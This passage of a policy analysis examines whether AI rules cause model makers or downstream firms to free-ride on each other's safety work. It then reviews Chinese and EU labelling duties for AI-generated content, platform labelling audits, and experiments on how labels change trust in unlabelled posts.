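The clearest test would be a minimum standard for downstream products, set slightly below current practice, with no similar rule for model makers. Laufer and colleagues' game predicts that model makers can respond by putting in less effort, while Tsoy's predicts no change. New York City's hiring law covers only the downstream side, but it is not a good test because it sets no minimum impact ratio and few employers visibly comply.

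Researchers would need to measure how safe a model is before any specialist improves it. They could test successive versions of the bare model on tasks from a regulated field, such as ranking job applicants, and on tasks from unregulated fields, such as answering questions about deliveries. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 8% on the hiring tasks and from 10% to 5% on the delivery tasks. By difference-in-differences, the maker has progressed 3 percentage points less on hiring than expected, which would be evidence of free-riding. The comparison would miss any cuts to safety work that serves both fields.

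The EU's high-risk duties, due in December 2027, offer an imperfect opportunity for such a test because the rules will not cover downstream firms alone. Makers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025. If those duties prevent free-riding, a finding of no change would fit both theories.

Contracts would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could check whether makers agree on prices before or after they develop a model, and whether a customer pays less when it has to do more safety work. Makers and their business customers have this information but rarely publish it. A regulator that already asks both for documentation could collect it.

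Researchers could use rules for model makers to test Tsoy's other prediction, that downstream firms cut their own safety work as the model improves. Laufer and colleagues' game predicts, by contrast, that the downstream specialist's contribution stays the same. California's law is a poor test, because it concerns catastrophic risks that a travel agency never tested for. A better test would use records of how many hours customers spent checking for ordinary errors, such as false medical claims, before and after a rule made model makers reduce them.

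## Required labels and people's own checking of AI content

Users can also leave safety work to those the law regulates. Someone who sees a striking picture online can look for its source, search for other copies or check it for errors. No law requires these checks. Laws in China and the EU now require labels on much AI-made content, and any effect the labels have on people's own checking is spillover.

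Required labels could increase or reduce people's own checking. They might remind people that AI images are common and lead them to question every picture. Or people might rely on the labels and trust any picture without one, much as players in the laboratory games gave less voluntarily once a rule took part of their money.

### Who must label what

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Companies that generate such content must write an implicit label into the file's metadata, which viewers do not normally see. For some types of content, they must also add an explicit label that people can see or hear.

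Chinese platforms must check the metadata of uploaded content and notify viewers in one of three ways. If the metadata show that AI made the content, the platform tells viewers that it is AI-made. If only the uploader says so, the platform tells viewers that it might be AI-made. If the platform itself finds traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI. Uploaders must declare AI content, and nobody may maliciously remove a label.

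Yu Yonghe, an official at China's internet regulator, gave early figures in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Within four months, major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and major social platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. These figures don't give a labelling rate, because people never post most of what they generate. In an official survey, 60% of internet users said the labels helped them recognise AI content. The survey results Yu cites do not show whether people became more or less careful with unlabelled content.

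Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI generators to put a machine-readable mark in their output. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Deployers, who use the generators, must visibly disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission counts anything that could plausibly exist as existing, so a realistic picture of a street accident that never happened can qualify, while a picture of a dragon generally does not. Deployers must also disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

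### What stays unlabelled

The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which may cover much of what people post on social media. Makers of obviously artistic or satirical works can disclose less prominently. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the draft guidelines also exempted deepfakes that were circulating before 2 August 2026.

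EU disclosure rules cover some foreign content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a company outside the EU must disclose a deepfake if it foresees that people in the EU will see it, for example because the company posts it on the open internet. The company has no such duty if the content reaches the EU through channels it could not foresee or control.

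The Act does not require social media platforms to label what others post, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society and lists labels as one optional measure. Viewers may therefore never see a label on content that the law required to be marked when it was generated. The mark itself may also be lost, since a screenshot can remove a mark stored in the metadata.

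Researchers have uploaded AI content to platforms to test how often the platforms label it. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five platforms had labelled 169 of its 516 AI posts, or 33%. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes Indicator's second test, in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested 17 files from ten AI tools, and the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

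| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The rise is consistent with the EU's duties starting in August, but the tests used different tools, and the September test had only 8 to 17 uploads per platform. Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable AI signals, as did most of the 23 uploads that the platforms failed to label.

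Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined posts by other people. They searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and judged by eye which posts in a sample were deepfakes. Of the 43 they found, 14 (33%) had a platform label, so most deepfakes that users see on these subjects carry no platform label. The 33% is not a compliance rate, because some posters may have been exempt and some posts may predate the duty.

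### Labels that no law requires

Some labelling goes beyond the AI Act. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require people who post realistic AI videos to label them, including the private users whom the Act exempts. X offers a label but does not require it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 141 posts made with AI or 3D software in their sample, and about 82 of these (58%) had a platform label or another visible disclosure. The whole sample contained only 75 deepfakes, so at least seven of the disclosures, and probably many more, were on other content.

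The AI Act may not be the reason platforms label AI content. TikTok had labelling guidelines in 2023, and Meta was labelling AI images in 2024, before the Act's duties applied. YouTube began detecting and labelling AI videos automatically in May 2026, three months before Article 50 took effect. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* notes that YouTube did not explicitly present the change as compliance. YouTube may have acted in anticipation of the law, under pressure from the Digital Services Act, or because viewers wanted it.

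Creators may label less of their own AI content as platforms label more of it. Earlier audits found that creators had applied most of the labels, but in the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected at the end of August 2026, creators had applied 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37% on TikTok. The creators' share could have fallen because platforms got better at detecting AI content, even if no creator stopped labelling. But creators have a reason to stop, because some studies have found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI.

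### Fact-check warnings and the implied truth effect

Concern about unlabelled content predates AI labels. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand published experiments in which some news headlines carried fact-check warnings. People believed those headlines less, but they believed headlines without a warning slightly more. The researchers called this increase the implied truth effect. Readers may have assumed that fact-checkers had looked at the other headlines and found nothing wrong.

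*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) converts the results to a scale from 0 (complete disbelief) to 100 (complete belief). On that scale, the warnings in the first experiment lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 3.2 points and raised belief in the others by 1.1. Larger warnings in a second experiment strengthened both effects, and the rise in belief was still about a third of the fall. The rise disappeared when the researchers also used "verified" tags.

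Trusting unlabelled content more is partly reasonable. Suppose a feed contains 100 AI images and 100 real photographs, and labels then appear on 70 of the AI images. The share of unlabelled images that come from AI falls from half to 23% (30 of 130). A user who becomes more trusting of unlabelled images will be right more often about the real photographs but more easily fooled by the 30 unlabelled AI images.

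### Experiments with AI labels

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested labels on AI images in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI images and six with real news photographs, and rated whether the event shown had taken place. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images had a label, which was "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

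Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 9 points out of 100. Seeing labels also raised belief in unlabelled images by 1.9 points, a small but statistically significant increase. Most of that increase may have been harmless, because belief rose by 2.4 points for real photographs and by only 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images. The 1.1-point rise could be due to chance, and the study was too small to establish whether the two increases differ.

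*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments on 11,044 people, using political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. People also became less willing to believe and share posts with labelled images, even when the posts were true.

An AI label indicates how a picture was made, but not whether the accompanying claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) separated the two by showing 1,354 people in the United States and the EU true and false news posts, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images.

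Labels on AI images made participants slightly worse overall at telling true posts from false ones. They correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labelled AI images, compared with 82.1% when the images had no label. But participants in the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, by about 3 percentage points for a typical participant and post, according to the study's statistical model. They also believed fewer true claims illustrated with AI images. Participants seemed to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. If labels had made them think harder about everything, their judgements of all posts should have improved.

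The best evidence of wider caution comes from *It Works When It Works*, which reports two experiments with political images. In the second, seeing labelled AI images had almost no total effect on how people judged later AI images without labels. The paper's explanation is that labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and the two effects cancelled out. The balance could differ on a platform where people see labels every day.

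Studies also disagree about how labels affect the content that carries them:

- *It Works When It Works* found that labels did not change whether people thought the images were truthful.
- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a representative British sample, found that a label lowered the perceived accuracy of a text but had limited effects beyond that.
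- Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found with 1,601 Americans that people believed the labels, but the messages persuaded them just as well.
- Lin and Zhang showed 433 people short science texts. A label made correct texts less credible and false ones more credible.

These experiments mostly recorded what people believed rather than whether they looked anything up, so more trust in unlabelled posts is only indirect evidence that people check less. Researchers could measure checking directly by adding a source link to each post and counting how many people open it, with and without labels elsewhere in the feed.

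### When labels leave people more deceived

Suppose a user sees 100 false posts with AI images in a month and, without labels, would believe 20 of them. Labels then appear on 70 of the posts, but the user still believes 10% of these because they overlook or ignore some labels. Ten of the 100 posts are scams, which have no labels because the scammers remove the marks. The table shows how many posts deceive the user if the share of unlabelled posts they believe rises from 20% to 30%, or to 50%.

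| Posts that deceive the user | No labels | Labels, trust in the rest at 30% | Labels, trust in the rest at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 70 posts that get labels | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| The 30 posts that do not | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| All 100 posts | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| The 10 scams, part of the 30 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

At 30%, the labels help overall, although the user falls for more scams. At 50%, the user is deceived more often than before the law. The break-even point is about 43%, where the unlabelled posts deceive the user 13 times and cancel out the 7 deceptions that the labels prevent.

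In general, labels increase the number of AI posts that deceive people if

*r* ÷ *f* > *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the share of AI posts with a label, *f* is the fall in belief in labelled posts and *r* is the rise in belief in the rest. If 70% have labels, the rise must be more than 2.3 times the fall. If only 33% do, as with the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, it must be more than about half the fall.

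The measured effects are below both limits. In the German experiment, belief in all unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much as belief in labelled images fell, so labels would increase overall belief in AI fakes only if they covered less than about 17% of them. This estimate treats belief ratings as counts of deceived people and assumes that trust in unlabelled posts does not keep growing over months of use. But if labels barely reduce belief in labelled posts, as some of the experiments found, even a small rise in trust in unlabelled posts would outweigh the benefit.

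The formula also leaves out false posts with real photographs, such as an old picture of a flood presented as new. These posts will not carry an AI label. If the user also sees 100 of them, and the share the user believes rises from 30% to 35%, the posts deceive the user five more times, which is more than the four deceptions the labels prevent in the table's middle column.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues' results suggest that increased belief in false posts with human-made images could matter more than unlabelled AI images. In their experiment, labels lowered belief in false posts with AI images by about 3 percentage points and raised belief in false posts with human-made images by about the same amount. If both effects hold outside the experiment, labels reduce deception overall only when false posts with AI images outnumber those with human-made images.

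One remedy is to label real photographs too, as Pennycook and colleagues did with "verified" headlines. C2PA, the technical standard that many platforms use to recognise AI images, can also record where a real photograph came from. But Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms removed most of these marks from the files they processed. Until platforms keep these records, viewers who expect a "verified" tag could doubt a genuine photograph that lacks one.
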